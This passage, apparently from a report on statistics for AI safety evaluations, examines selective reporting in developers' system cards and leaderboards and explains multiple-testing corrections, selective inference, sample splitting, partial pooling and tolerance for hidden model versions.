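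By November the estimates were closer to the threshold. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated, a few days before the new card, that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold. If the threshold was still a doubling, the estimate of 1.9 is below it. But ruling out a crossing requires the whole plausible range to be below the threshold, and this range extends well above it.

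The card for Mythos 5.2 also contains a summary by METR (2026), which judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR states in the summary that its observations date from 23 September and concern an early version of the model, and it directs readers to its newer assessment. The card came out on 9 November, so readers can see that the evidence is older than the release.

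### Unfavourable results

If a developer published only favourable results, readers could notice, because a complete set of comparisons between two equally safe models should favour the old one about half the time. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card compares the model with Opus 5 on eight measures of harmlessness, user wellbeing and bias. Two favour the new model, four favour the old one and two are about equal. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models it tested as agents.

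This is good evidence against the crudest kind of selection, at least in that part of the card, but a developer could still publish moderate losses and leave out the worst.

Anthropic also corrects its system cards after publication and lists the corrections at the front. Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5 in June, it corrected the effort level at which the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high". The correction implies that Anthropic had tried at least two effort levels and knew which gave the best score, so readers can allow for the winner's curse.

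### Missing kinds of safety test

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that most companies reported only one of two kinds of evaluation. Pre-mitigation evaluations measure what a model could do without its safeguards, and post-mitigation evaluations measure whether the safeguards work.

OpenAI reported both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results for its o1 model. Anthropic reported capability tests on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but no post-mitigation results. Google reported only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5. Alibaba published basic post-mitigation results for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation for R1. This has since changed, at least at Anthropic, whose 2026 cards include both.

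A developer that reports no result for an evaluation may never have run it. But Meta said that it had tested Llama 3.1 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and reported only that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". By its own account, Meta had results that it did not publish. Without the number of participants or tasks, readers can't tell whether the test was large enough to detect an uplift.

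Developers can have a good reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon might help someone build it. That justifies withholding the tasks and answers, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the number of tests and how many the model passed.

Bowen and colleagues also showed how different the two halves, knowledge and compliance, can look. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

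| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

The o1 model belongs with GPT-4o when judged only on knowledge and with Gemini 1.5 Pro when judged only on compliance. A developer that published only the compliance rate would make no statistical error, but readers would not learn how much depends on the safeguards working.

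### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Medical researchers can study selective reporting more directly because a clinical trial's protocol lists the planned outcomes before the results exist. Anyone with the protocol can see whether the published article has a different main outcome.

Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, compared the protocols of 102 Danish trials with the articles that followed. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or omitted at least one primary outcome. On average, the articles reported half of a trial's efficacy outcomes in too little detail to pool with results from other trials.

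In the same comparison, the odds that an article fully reported an efficacy outcome were 2.4 times as high if the outcome was statistically significant. This partial preference inflates the error rate much less than always choosing the best result would. If researchers fully report half of their non-significant outcomes, odds 2.4 times as high mean that they fully report about 71% of the significant ones. Where a treatment has no effect, the share of fully reported outcomes that are false positives then rises from 5% to about 7%.

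For harms the ratio was 4.7. Researchers reported significant differences in harms more fully, but such differences can favour either treatment, so this doesn't mean that they hid side effects.

Even with a protocol, it can be unclear when researchers changed an outcome. If they changed it before they knew which patients received which treatment, the results can't have influenced them. Hong and colleagues made such a change in their laboratory trial of AI help in biology.

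AI developers do not usually publish a list of planned tests before they evaluate a model. The nearest substitute is the previous system card, since readers expect the next one to report the same tests. It is a weak substitute because developers can add tests at any time and may have good reasons to drop old ones.

Asking the developer may not settle the matter either. Chan and colleagues sent the trial researchers a questionnaire about unreported outcomes. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said there were none, although the protocols or articles clearly showed otherwise.

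## Corrections when every candidate test is known

A reader who knows every candidate test can correct for the developer's choice among them. The usual corrections require stronger evidence from every test, so they remain valid however the developer chose. Other methods adjust only the chosen result to account for how it was selected.

### Four corrections applied to ten p-values

Suppose the developer tests the new model against its predecessor on all ten benchmarks and gets these one-sided p-values:

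0.0010, 0.0053, 0.0066, 0.018, 0.041, 0.09, 0.22, 0.38, 0.61, 0.85

Five of the ten p-values are below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides this threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005, and only the smallest p-value meets it. The correction works whether or not the tests are independent.

For ten independent tests, the Šidák correction brings the familywise error rate to exactly 5% by setting each test's level to 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or 0.00512. This is only slightly less strict than Bonferroni's 0.005, and the result here is the same.

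Holm's method loosens the significance level after each p-value that passes. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 0.05/9, the third with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here the second p-value, 0.0053, passes because it is below 0.0056, but the third, 0.0066, fails because it is above 0.00625. The developer can therefore claim two improvements.

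Holm's method keeps the error rate at 5%. Suppose that m of the null hypotheses are true. When the tester first rejects one of them, all m are still on the list, so its p-value is at most 0.05/m. The chance that any of the m true null hypotheses produces a p-value that small is at most m × 0.05/m, or 5%. Holm's method rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and needs no extra assumptions, so there is little reason to use plain Bonferroni for p-values.

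The maximum-statistic method makes use of the correlation between the tests. The tester works out how large the largest of the ten test statistics would be if the models were equally safe, and uses the value it exceeds in only 5% of datasets as the cutoff for every test. Shuffling is a simple way to find this cutoff:

1. For each prompt, swap the two models' answers with a probability of one half. Swap related prompts, such as translations, together.
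2. Recalculate all ten test statistics and record the largest.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

For independent tests, the cutoff is the same as Šidák's. If every pair of statistics has a correlation of 0.5, as might happen if the benchmarks were translations of one another, the cutoff is 2.45 standard errors (a p-value of 0.0072), and three of the ten results pass.

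| Method | Level each p-value must reach | Improvements found |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 5 |
| Bonferroni | 0.005 | 1 |
| Šidák | 0.00512 | 1 |
| Holm | 0.005, then 0.0056, 0.00625 and so on | 2 |
| Maximum statistic, correlation 0.5 | 0.0072 | 3 |

Adding a near-copy of a benchmark to the list makes the Bonferroni level stricter but hardly changes the maximum-statistic cutoff, because the copy adds almost no chance of a false positive.

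The same corrections work for rule-out claims. In the earlier example, a model passes a test if it completes at most 13 of 100 dangerous tasks. A model whose true rate is exactly at the 20% threshold has a 21% chance of passing at least one of five such tests. A Bonferroni correction for five tests lowers the limit to 10 tasks and that chance to 2.8%. The lower limit also makes a safe model less likely to pass. For a model with a true rate of 10%, the chance of passing a given test falls from 88% to 58%.

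### What the correction costs

The number of prompts a test needs is proportional to (c + 0.84)², where c is the cutoff in standard errors and 0.84 is the value that gives 80% power. A single one-sided 5% test has c = 1.645. With a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, c = 2.576, and the ratio is

(2.576 + 0.84)² / (1.645 + 0.84)² = 1.89.

Each benchmark therefore needs about 89% more prompts to keep 80% power. A developer who would have used 1,000 prompts needs about 1,890.

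| Number of tests | Extra prompts per benchmark | Power without extra prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 64% |
| 5 | 62% | 56% |
| 10 | 89% | 46% |
| 20 | 115% | 37% |
| 100 | 176% | 21% |

Increasing the number of tests from ten to 100 less than doubles the extra prompts needed. With the maximum-statistic cutoff at a correlation of 0.5, ten tests require 75% more prompts.

These figures are for detecting an improvement on one particular benchmark. If the new model is better on all ten benchmarks, testing on all of them with a correction is more likely to detect an improvement than testing on only one. Suppose the new model's true rate of harmful answers is 7% on every benchmark, compared with 10% for the old model, and each benchmark has 500 prompts. A corrected test detects the improvement on a given benchmark only 14% of the time, but at least one of the ten tests detects it 78% of the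 time. A test on a single benchmark named in advance would detect it 47% of the time.

In that case, a single test of the average across all ten benchmarks is even better. It needs no correction if the developer names it in advance, and it would detect this improvement more than 99% of the time. It would usually miss an improvement confined to one benchmark, because averaging across all ten reduces that improvement to a tenth of its size.

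### Intervals that hold after any choice of model

Sometimes the candidates are different statistical models of the same data. An analyst studying what makes an AI model answer harmfully might record ten features of each prompt, then keep only some in the regression. The choice may involve a formal rule, a look at some graphs and a later change of mind, so nobody could write down the whole procedure.

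Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid Post-Selection Inference*, give confidence intervals that remain valid however the analyst chooses a regression model. With ten predictors there are 1,023 possible models, and each predictor appears in 512 of them. A predictor's coefficient generally differs between models because it measures the predictor's association with the outcome after adjusting for the other predictors in the model, so there are up to 5,120 coefficients. Berk and colleagues apply the maximum-statistic method to all of them, finding a constant K such that, in 95% of datasets, every estimate lies within K standard errors of its true value. In those datasets all the intervals are correct, including the ones the analyst reports.

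The intervals are wide because they must allow for an analyst who searches all the models for the most impressive coefficient. For ten predictors and a known error variance, K is between about 2.8 and 4.3, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval. The low end applies when the predictors are unrelated, because each predictor's coefficient is then the same in every model and there are only ten to cover. K grows with the number of predictors p, at a rate between √(log p) and √p that depends on how the predictors are related. If the analyst follows a written rule, a smaller constant specific to that rule is enough, though it can be hard to calculate.

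Leeb, Pötscher and Ewald (2015), in *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection*, checked how much protection the wider intervals of Berk and colleagues add under common selection rules. In one scenario, ignoring the selection did fairly little harm, since ordinary 95% intervals still contained the selected model's coefficient at least 91% of the time. The wider intervals contained it at least 96% of the time.

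But both kinds of interval are designed to contain the coefficient in the selected model. When Leeb and colleagues checked how often the intervals contained the coefficient in the full model, worst-case coverage fell to 56% and 62%. Leeb and Pötscher had shown that dropping a relevant variable biases the remaining estimates, and a somewhat wider interval does not help much. The intervals therefore help only an analyst who wants to know about the selected model. At least one of the three critics considers that aim debatable, because the meaning of the coefficient then depends on the data.

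### Conditioning on the result that won

Simultaneous methods correct for all ten benchmarks even though the developer publishes only one. Conditional methods try to avoid this by assessing only how surprising the published result is, given that its benchmark was chosen over the other nine.

*Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews the approach. Suppose each benchmark's result follows a normal distribution around its true value. Because the winning result must be higher than the runner-up's, it follows a truncated normal distribution once the runner-up's value is fixed. This is the usual bell curve with everything below the runner-up's value removed and the rest scaled up to a total probability of 1. A p-value or confidence interval based on this curve accounts for the selection.

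Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, shows that the conditional test divides the smallest p-value by the second smallest and compares the result with 5%. If the null hypothesis for the test with the smallest p-value is true, that p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the second smallest.

In the list of ten p-values, the ratio is 0.0010/0.0053, or 0.19, so the improvement is not significant under the conditional test, although it easily passed Bonferroni. If the second-smallest p-value had been 0.04, the ratio would have been 0.025 and the same result would have passed. The conditional test therefore penalises the developer for a strong second result, even though a second strong result is further evidence that the new model is safer.

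Confidence intervals behave the same way. The table shows how far the conditional 95% lower bound lies below the winning result for the example's standard error of 1.90 percentage points.

| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Distance to the lower bound | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard errors | 30 standard errors | 57 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
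| 3 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

With Bonferroni, the bound for ten benchmarks is always 2.6 standard errors, or 4.9 points, from the estimate. The conditional bound is tighter only if the winner leads the runner-up by more than about 1.3 standard errors. When the true improvement is the same on all ten benchmarks, that happens in about 8% of datasets.

The bound falls so far after a narrow win because the analysis conditions on the benchmark having won. A benchmark with a very poor true result would rarely win, but if it did, it would win narrowly, so a narrow win is compatible with almost any true value. According to Neufeld and colleagues, Kivaranovic and Leeb proved in 2021 that intervals of this kind have infinite expected length.

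One remedy is to choose the winner partly at random. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the analyst picks each candidate with a probability that rises steeply with its score, so the top scorer usually wins but a close rival sometimes does. The choice then depends less on the data, which leaves more information for estimating the winner's value. In one simulation, the truncated-normal intervals were about six times as long as this method's. The method would suit estimating the ability of a leaderboard's top-ranked models. However, someone must fix the random seed beforehand, because otherwise a developer could redraw until a preferred candidate won.

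Another remedy, hybrid inference, combines the conditional and simultaneous approaches so that the interval cannot be much longer than the simultaneous one. Sood finds that it always improves on dividing the 5% error rate between the two approaches and taking the better bound, but never by much.

### Choosing on half the prompts and testing on the rest

Sample splitting separates the choice from the test. The developer runs both models on 250 of each benchmark's 500 prompts, uses any method to pick a benchmark, and then tests only that benchmark on its other 250 prompts. Because those prompts played no part in the choice, an ordinary 5% test is valid and the estimate has no winner's curse. Nobody has to know how the developer chose the benchmark or how many the developer considered, provided the developer looks at the second half only once.

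Related prompts must stay on the same side of the split. If a question is in the first half and its translation is in the second, a lucky answer can influence both which test is chosen and that test's result in the second half.

Splitting leaves only half the data for the reported test. The table compares splitting with a Bonferroni correction on the full 500 prompts. In the second row, the other nine benchmarks show no true improvement.

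| True rate of harmful answers (old model: 10%) | Bonferroni, all prompts | Split in half |
|---|---|---|
| 7% on all ten benchmarks | 78% | 29% |
| 5% on one benchmark | 53% | 39% |

The first row gives the chance of finding an improvement on at least one benchmark, and the second gives the chance of finding it on the benchmark that really improved. Splitting the data does worse in both rows. In the second row, the developer picks the right benchmark from the first half of the data only 64% of the time, and the smaller test on the second half then has about a 60% chance of confirming the improvement.

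*Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing* (Guo and Romano, 2017) similarly concludes that, for very large numbers of tests, even the best possible split does only as well as Bonferroni. The advantage of splitting is that it works when the developer can't list the candidate tests.

In a variant called data carving, the developer chooses the test using the first half of the data but runs it on all the data, with a conditional correction for the half that influenced the choice. Data carving is more powerful than splitting, but the developer must be able to describe the selection rule mathematically, and ready-made software is scarce.

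An analyst who has only one number for each candidate, such as a published average, cannot split the underlying data. Data thinning instead adds noise to divide the number itself into two parts. If a result Y is normal with a known standard error σ, the analyst draws a normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ/2, adds it to Y/2 to get one part, and subtracts it from Y/2 to get the other. The two parts are independent, and each carries half the information. The analyst can choose the winner from the first parts and estimate its value from the second. The independence depends on knowing σ, which is a problem for safety scores whose standard errors leave out the grader's mistakes.

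### Screening without a penalty

A developer can sometimes use all the data to drop unpromising tests and then correct only for those that remain. This works if the numbers used for screening are independent of the final test statistics whenever the null hypotheses are true.

Guo and Romano study many samples from normal distributions and ask which have a nonzero mean. They screen each sample by the sum of its squared values and run a t test only on those that score high. The sum of squares tends to be larger when the mean is not zero, so the screen picks promising samples. When the mean is zero, the sum of squares is independent of the t statistic, so the correction only needs to count the samples that pass the screen. If 50 of 10,000 pass, each is tested at a level of 0.05/50 instead of 0.05/10,000. Holm's method also works on the samples that pass.

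The developer can filter the ten benchmarks in a similar way, by adding up the harmful answers from both models on each benchmark and dropping the benchmarks with low totals, which leave little room for improvement. If the two models are equally safe, the total is uncorrelated with the difference between their counts, and nearly independent of it. With three benchmarks left, each test has a level of 1.67% instead of 0.5%. The chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 10% to 7% on a given benchmark rises from 14% to 28%.

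Choosing the test with the most harmful answers, counting only the old model's, raises the false-positive rate to 24.7%, as in the earlier example, even though this rule looks almost the same as the previous one.

Jonker, van Schijndel and Cator (2024) apply screening to genetics in *Two-stage testing for interactions in a high dimensional setting*. They first test each genetic marker on its own and then test for interactions only among the markers that pass. A study of a million markers has about 500 billion pairs that might interact, but if 100 markers pass, the correction only has to cover 4,950 pairs.

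They also warn that each final test must be independent of all the screening results together, not just of each one separately. For example, whether two fair coin tosses match is independent of the first toss and of the second, but the tosses always match when both are heads.

### Which guarantee to want

Bonferroni and the truncated normal answer different questions, and statisticians disagree about which one matters after a selection.

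Neufeld and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets in which one candidate had a true value of 4 standard errors and all the others had a true value of zero. In each dataset, they picked the candidate with the highest result and calculated a 90% interval for it.

| | Bonferroni interval | Uncorrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 98.3% | 85.2% |
| Datasets in which the best candidate won | 100% | 93.6% |
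| Datasets in which another candidate won | 81.1% | 0% |

The percentages show how often the interval contained the selected candidate's true value. Overall, Bonferroni's coverage was much higher than required. But when the wrong candidate was selected, coverage fell below 90%, because a candidate with a true value of zero can score higher than one with a true value of 4 only when the random error is exceptionally large.

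Neufeld and colleagues consider this a serious fault. They give the example of a government that tries several programmes and adopts the one with the best result. With Bonferroni, the estimate is least reliable when the government has adopted the wrong programme, so a government that chooses wrongly is "wrong twice". They accept that others may reasonably prefer the overall guarantee, and that the conditional guarantee can be so strict that it leaves almost no power.

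The same figures can also support using Bonferroni. They imply that the wrong candidate won in about 9% of datasets, and that in only about 1.7% of all datasets did the wrong candidate win and its Bonferroni interval miss its true value. Someone who cares about the share of all published claims that are wrong would accept that rate.

Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, argue for the overall guarantee. They treat selecting and testing hypotheses as one procedure because the same analyst does both. From that point of view, for every conditional method there is an unconditional one that controls the same overall error rate and rejects at least as many hypotheses. They call the proof "completely trivial", since a method that controls the error rate after every possible selection also controls it on average.

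Their simplest example shows where conditional methods lose power. An analyst has two independent tests and discards any p-value above a cutoff, say 0.5. Under a true null hypothesis, a p-value that survives is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so the analyst doubles it, then corrects again for testing twice if both survive. When both null hypotheses are true, a quarter of datasets have no surviving p-value and so can't produce a false positive, which makes the overall error rate 3.75% rather than 5%. An unconditional method can use the remaining 1.25% to detect more real effects, but a conditional method can't, because it must keep the error rate to 5% within each possible selection.

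This argument counts only rejections and overall errors, so it does not refute someone who wants the conditional guarantee for its own sake. Bakshi and colleagues say that the choice between conditional and overall guarantees depends on the question. Someone asking whether drug A works, after it won the trial, needs a conditional guarantee, while an overall guarantee may be enough for someone asking whether the winning treatment works, whichever it is.

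The claim "the new model is safer", when supported by whichever benchmark came out best, is of the latter kind, so Holm's method or the maximum statistic suits it. The conditional guarantee is easier to justify when readers will act on the size of the improvement on the named benchmark. The two guarantees also coincide where false positives are the greatest concern. If the models are equally safe on ten similar, unrelated benchmarks, a Bonferroni test has an error rate of about 4.9% whichever benchmark comes out best, because a lucky result doesn't have to beat a real improvement on another benchmark.

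### Partial pooling

Some Bayesian statisticians reject the whole approach. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that two treatments or groups almost never have exactly equal effects, so the type 1 error rate is unimportant. They worry more about getting the direction of a difference wrong or badly misjudging its size. They recommend leaving the intervals at their usual confidence level and moving the estimates towards one another.

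The method, called partial pooling, treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution. Let T be the standard deviation of the true effects and S the standard error of each result. The pooled estimate for one benchmark is

average of all benchmarks + T² / (T² + S²) × (own result − average).

This is the same fraction that told us how much of the gain from choosing among model versions was real. Pooling therefore removes the part of the winner's lead that is likely to be luck.

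Suppose the best of ten benchmarks shows an improvement of 4.0 points with a standard error of 1.90, which is significant on its own, while the average improvement over all ten is 0.5 points. If the true improvements have a standard deviation of 1 point, pooling keeps only 0.22 of the gap between that benchmark and the average. The pooled estimate is then 1.3 points with an uncertainty of about 0.9, which is weak evidence of an improvement on that benchmark. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the pooled estimate is 3.6, close to the original 4.0. In practice, the analyst also estimates this standard deviation from the data.

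Gelman and colleagues tested this with simulations based on a study of coaching for a college admission test in eight schools. The true effects differed little compared with the noise. The usual method found at least one significant difference among the 28 pairs of schools in 47% of simulations, and partial pooling did so in 5%. Of the significant differences, 63% had the right sign with the usual method and 89% with partial pooling.

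Pooling can also find more differences than a classical correction. In a comparison of average mathematics scores across US states, where the true differences are large, pooling supported more confident claims than the official method, which corrected for the number of comparisons. Pooling adapts to how much the results vary, while a Bonferroni correction depends only on the number of tests.

Pooling gives this protection only under certain assumptions. Before seeing the results, the analyst must have no reason to expect a larger improvement on one benchmark than on another, or the model must account for that reason. The common distribution assumed for the true improvements must have roughly the right shape. The analyst must also include every benchmark that was tried. If the developer supplies only the five best results, their average is already too high, and pooling moves each estimate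 towards that inflated average.

Even when the assumptions are reasonable, pooling does not limit the error rate for each benchmark. Suppose the new model is 3 points safer on nine benchmarks and no safer on the tenth. Pooling raises the tenth benchmark's estimate to about 2.2 points on average, with an uncertainty of only 0.8, so the analyst will usually conclude that the model has improved there too. Pooling estimates a general improvement well, but it tends to hide a single exception, which may be the most important result in a safety evaluation.

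The authors say "usually" to allow for cases where the null hypothesis is nearly true. One example comes from a study that reported that attractive parents have more daughters. The authors counted 20 comparisons that the study's author could have made, and agreed that a Bonferroni correction, which would make the result non-significant, "may not be such a bad idea" in this case.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses partial pooling to fit one statistical model to 29,923 results from 54 language models on nine benchmarks. It includes a separate term for how well each language model does on each benchmark, because these differences in performance can change the rankings even if average ability stays the same.

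### Keeping every benchmark and weighting it

Another way to limit selection is to combine all the benchmarks into one score, but a developer can then give a favourable benchmark more influence by adding several near-copies of it. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) addresses this problem. It uses "multiplicity" to mean repeated benchmarks, not repeated significance tests, and its method does not correct the type 1 error rate.

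One study collected 5,371 scores that developers reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Its method fits a curve for each benchmark to put easy and hard benchmarks on the same ability scale. It then gives less weight to benchmarks whose written descriptions closely resemble those of other benchmarks. For a fixed list of benchmarks, these weights depend only on the descriptions, so nobody can adjust them to favour a model after seeing its scores.

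To test the weights, Lin and Lin added four exact copies of a benchmark and recalculated the ranking. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 places with the new weights. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies, the new weights did worse, with an average movement of 0.76 places compared with 0.68 for equal weights. Calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it has scores on, reduced the movement to 0.15 places.

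They also compared the full collection with a selected set of ten benchmarks. The full collection predicted models' rankings on held-out benchmarks better, raising the rank correlation by about 0.035. The gain fell to 0.024 after they removed benchmarks on which developers had used conflicting test settings. The 95% interval for this smaller gain, 0.002 to 0.050, narrowly excluded zero, but the p-value was 0.61 after a Holm correction for 20 comparisons.

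That correction covers the comparisons Lin and Lin had declared. They say they designed this part of the study after inspecting earlier outcomes, and that the correction does not account for the choices those outcomes prompted. They also warn that the scores developers did not report may follow a different pattern from the reported scores.

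## When the number of tests is not disclosed

To apply these corrections, a reader needs a list of the candidate tests, or at least their number. Suppose the developer publishes a single benchmark of 500 prompts on which the old model gave 50 harmful answers and the new one gave 25. The improvement is 5.0 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.0042. After a Bonferroni correction, the p-value is 0.042 with ten candidate tests and 0.084 with 20. The published figures are the same in both cases, so readers cannot tell from them which corrected value is right. The developer may not know either, because the candidate tests include those it would have run if the earlier ones had failed.

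A reader can still work out how many tests there could have been before the result stopped being significant.

### Rosenthal's file-drawer number

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal considered a similar question in his 1979 paper *The File Drawer Problem and Tolerance for Null Results*. In the worst case he imagined, journals publish the 5% of studies that are false positives, while the other 95% stay in researchers' file drawers.

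Rosenthal's method starts with K published studies of the same question. Each has a z-score, which is its result in standard errors. Adding the z-scores and dividing by √K gives a combined z-score. If N hidden studies have z-scores that average zero, they add nothing to the sum, but they raise the divisor to √(K + N). Setting the combined score equal to 1.645, the one-sided 5% cutoff, gives the file-drawer number:

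N = (sum of z-scores)² / 2.706 − K

Five of the ten p-values in the earlier list were below 0.05. Their z-scores add up to 11.96, so the file-drawer number is 143.0/2.706 − 5, or about 48. If the developer had published only those five, it would take about 48 hidden tests with an average z-score of zero to make the combined result non-significant.

The file-drawer number assumes that the hidden results average zero, which is too generous. If researchers hide results because they are weak, the hidden results will average less than zero when there is no real effect. Suppose researchers run 400 tests of true null hypotheses and publish only the 20 that are significant. Those 20 have an average z-score of about 2.06, which gives a file-drawer number of about 609. Only 380 tests are hidden, so the finding looks safe, although all 20 published results are false positives. The hidden tests have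 an average z-score of about −0.11, and together they cancel the published ones.

### A Bonferroni version for the ten benchmarks

A simpler calculation avoids this assumption. A result remains significant at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction for k tests if its p-value is at most 0.05/k. The largest such k is 0.05 divided by the p-value, rounded down. The table shows this number for results on one published benchmark, where the old model gave 50 harmful answers out of 500.

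| Harmful answers from the new model | Improvement | p-value | Most candidate tests the claim can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 3.2 points | 0.046 | 1 |
| 30 | 4.0 points | 0.018 | 2 |
| 27 | 4.6 points | 0.0077 | 6 |
| 25 | 5.0 points | 0.0042 | 11 |
| 20 | 6.0 points | 0.0008 | 63 |

The number of tests includes the published one. A reader who knows that the developer had ten benchmarks, but not how many it tried, can accept a drop to 25 harmful answers as an improvement, but not a drop to 27. This holds regardless of what the unpublished results were or how they were correlated.

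A rule-out claim might rest on a test of 100 tasks in which a model counts as dangerous if it can complete 20% of them. If the model completes 13 tasks, the claim holds only if no other test was tried. If it completes 10, the claim holds with up to 8 candidate tests, and if it completes 8, the claim holds with up to 58.

This number is the most tests the developer could have run with the finding still statistically significant. It is not an estimate of how many the developer ran, so the reader has to judge whether a larger number is plausible. Developers named 231 different benchmarks in their 2025 announcements. For the finding to remain significant after 231 tests, the new model in the example could give at most 16 harmful answers.

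The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary if the tests are correlated. With 25 harmful answers, the one-factor formula allows 12 tests at a correlation of 0, 19 at 0.5 and about 100 at 0.8. Tests on benchmarks with unrelated prompts have a correlation close to 0. Tests of several versions of one model on the same questions may have a correlation closer to 0.5 or 0.8.

### Hidden versions of one model

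Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, develop this idea for leaderboards. They consider a developer that privately scores k versions of a model and submits the best, which then appears just above a competitor's model. Their calculation has five steps:

1. They divide the chance error in each score into three parts. All models share the first, which comes from the difficulty of the questions. The developer's versions share the second, and the third is specific to one version.
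2. They define the margin as the highest score among the developer's versions minus the competitor's score. The first part of the error cancels out.
3. The null hypothesis is that none of the k versions is truly better than the competitor. To be safe, they assume that every version is exactly as good, because a worse version would be less likely to produce a false lead.
4. They work out the correlation r between the versions' margins, which depends on the correlation between two versions' scores (w) and between a version's score and the competitor's (b):

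   r = (1 + w − 2b) / (2 − 2b)

5. They put r into the one-factor formula for correlated tests and find the largest k at which the published margin is still significant at the 5% level.

Even if all the scores are independent (w and b are both zero), r is 0.5 because every margin subtracts the same competitor's score.

A reader can estimate b from the two published models but can't observe w, because the versions that weren't chosen are private. Yang and Chen therefore repeat the last step for many values of w and plot the results as a curve. If the versions are nearly identical, the tolerated number of tests is very large, because retesting almost the same model adds little chance of a lucky result. If they are less alike, the number falls towards the one for independent tests.

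The value of w must be the lowest correlation between any two versions, not the average. If a developer had 19 near-copies and one very different version, the average correlation would be high, but the different version would still give the developer a second chance at a lucky score.

One of their examples is the model that ranked first on the original Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, with a lead of 2.61 standard errors over the runner-up. That lead remains significant if up to 11 versions were tried under the Bonferroni correction, or up to 17 under the curve if every pair of versions has a correlation of at least 0.56. However, the correlation with the competitor and the standard error are also estimates, and errors in them may partly explain why the winning version won. The table shows the effect of allowing for these errors.

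| Lowest correlation between versions | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.707 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions tolerated, correcting the competitor correlation | 11 | 13 | 20 | 82 | 100 or more |
| Versions tolerated, correcting the standard error too | 7 | 8 | 11 | 30 | 100 or more |

At a correlation of 0.56, the full adjustment tolerates fewer versions than Bonferroni, because the Bonferroni figure treats the standard error as known.

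Yang and Chen use 27 versions as a reference because Singh and colleagues found that number for Meta on Chatbot Arena. For the first-place claim to still hold with 27 versions, every pair of hidden versions would need a correlation of at least 0.689 without the adjustments, or 0.849 with both. In the public model families that Yang and Chen measured on comparable combined scores, the highest minimum correlation between pairs within a family was 0.792.

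### Which correlation to use

The correlation that matters between two versions of a model is the correlation in the score used for the ranking. Pooling all the questions can make the correlation look higher, because the two versions usually agree on most of them. In one family of five fine-tuned models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions and 0.46 for the combined score.

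The combined score was the simple average of two benchmarks of very different sizes. MMLU has 14,042 questions and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has 1,319. Each benchmark counts for half of the score, but the smaller one has a much larger standard error, so it produced about 91% of the chance variation in the average. The versions' correlation was 0.94 on MMLU and only 0.40 on GSM8K. Weighting these by each benchmark's share of the variation gives

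0.91 × 0.40 + 0.09 × 0.94 = 0.45,

close to the measured 0.46. Pooling the questions gives MMLU most of the weight instead, because it has 91% of them.

This difference could reverse the verdict on the first-place claim. With 27 hidden versions, the claim would hold even after both adjustments if the versions' minimum correlation were 0.90, but it would not hold even without the adjustments if the minimum were 0.46. A safety score that gives large and small sets of prompts equal weight in its average has the same problem.

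The pooled figure isn't always too high. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects, as well as its individual questions, as a random sample, the score's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.92. A reader therefore has to decide what wider population the benchmark represents before choosing a correlation.

The typical correlation between versions' scores also varied with the training method. It was between 0.42 and 0.58 across several families produced by ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.81 in a family trained on pairs of better and worse answers, which changed the models less. Correlations from public models may therefore be a poor guide to unreleased versions that a developer trained in some other way.

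### Most leaderboard claims fail before any correction

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the answers of 395 models to 28,659 questions from six benchmarks. They examined 394 claims, each stating that one model is better than the model ranked just below it. For 391 of these claims, the lead was not significant even assuming the developer had tested only one version. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and two equally good models would produce a lead at least that large about 43% of the time.

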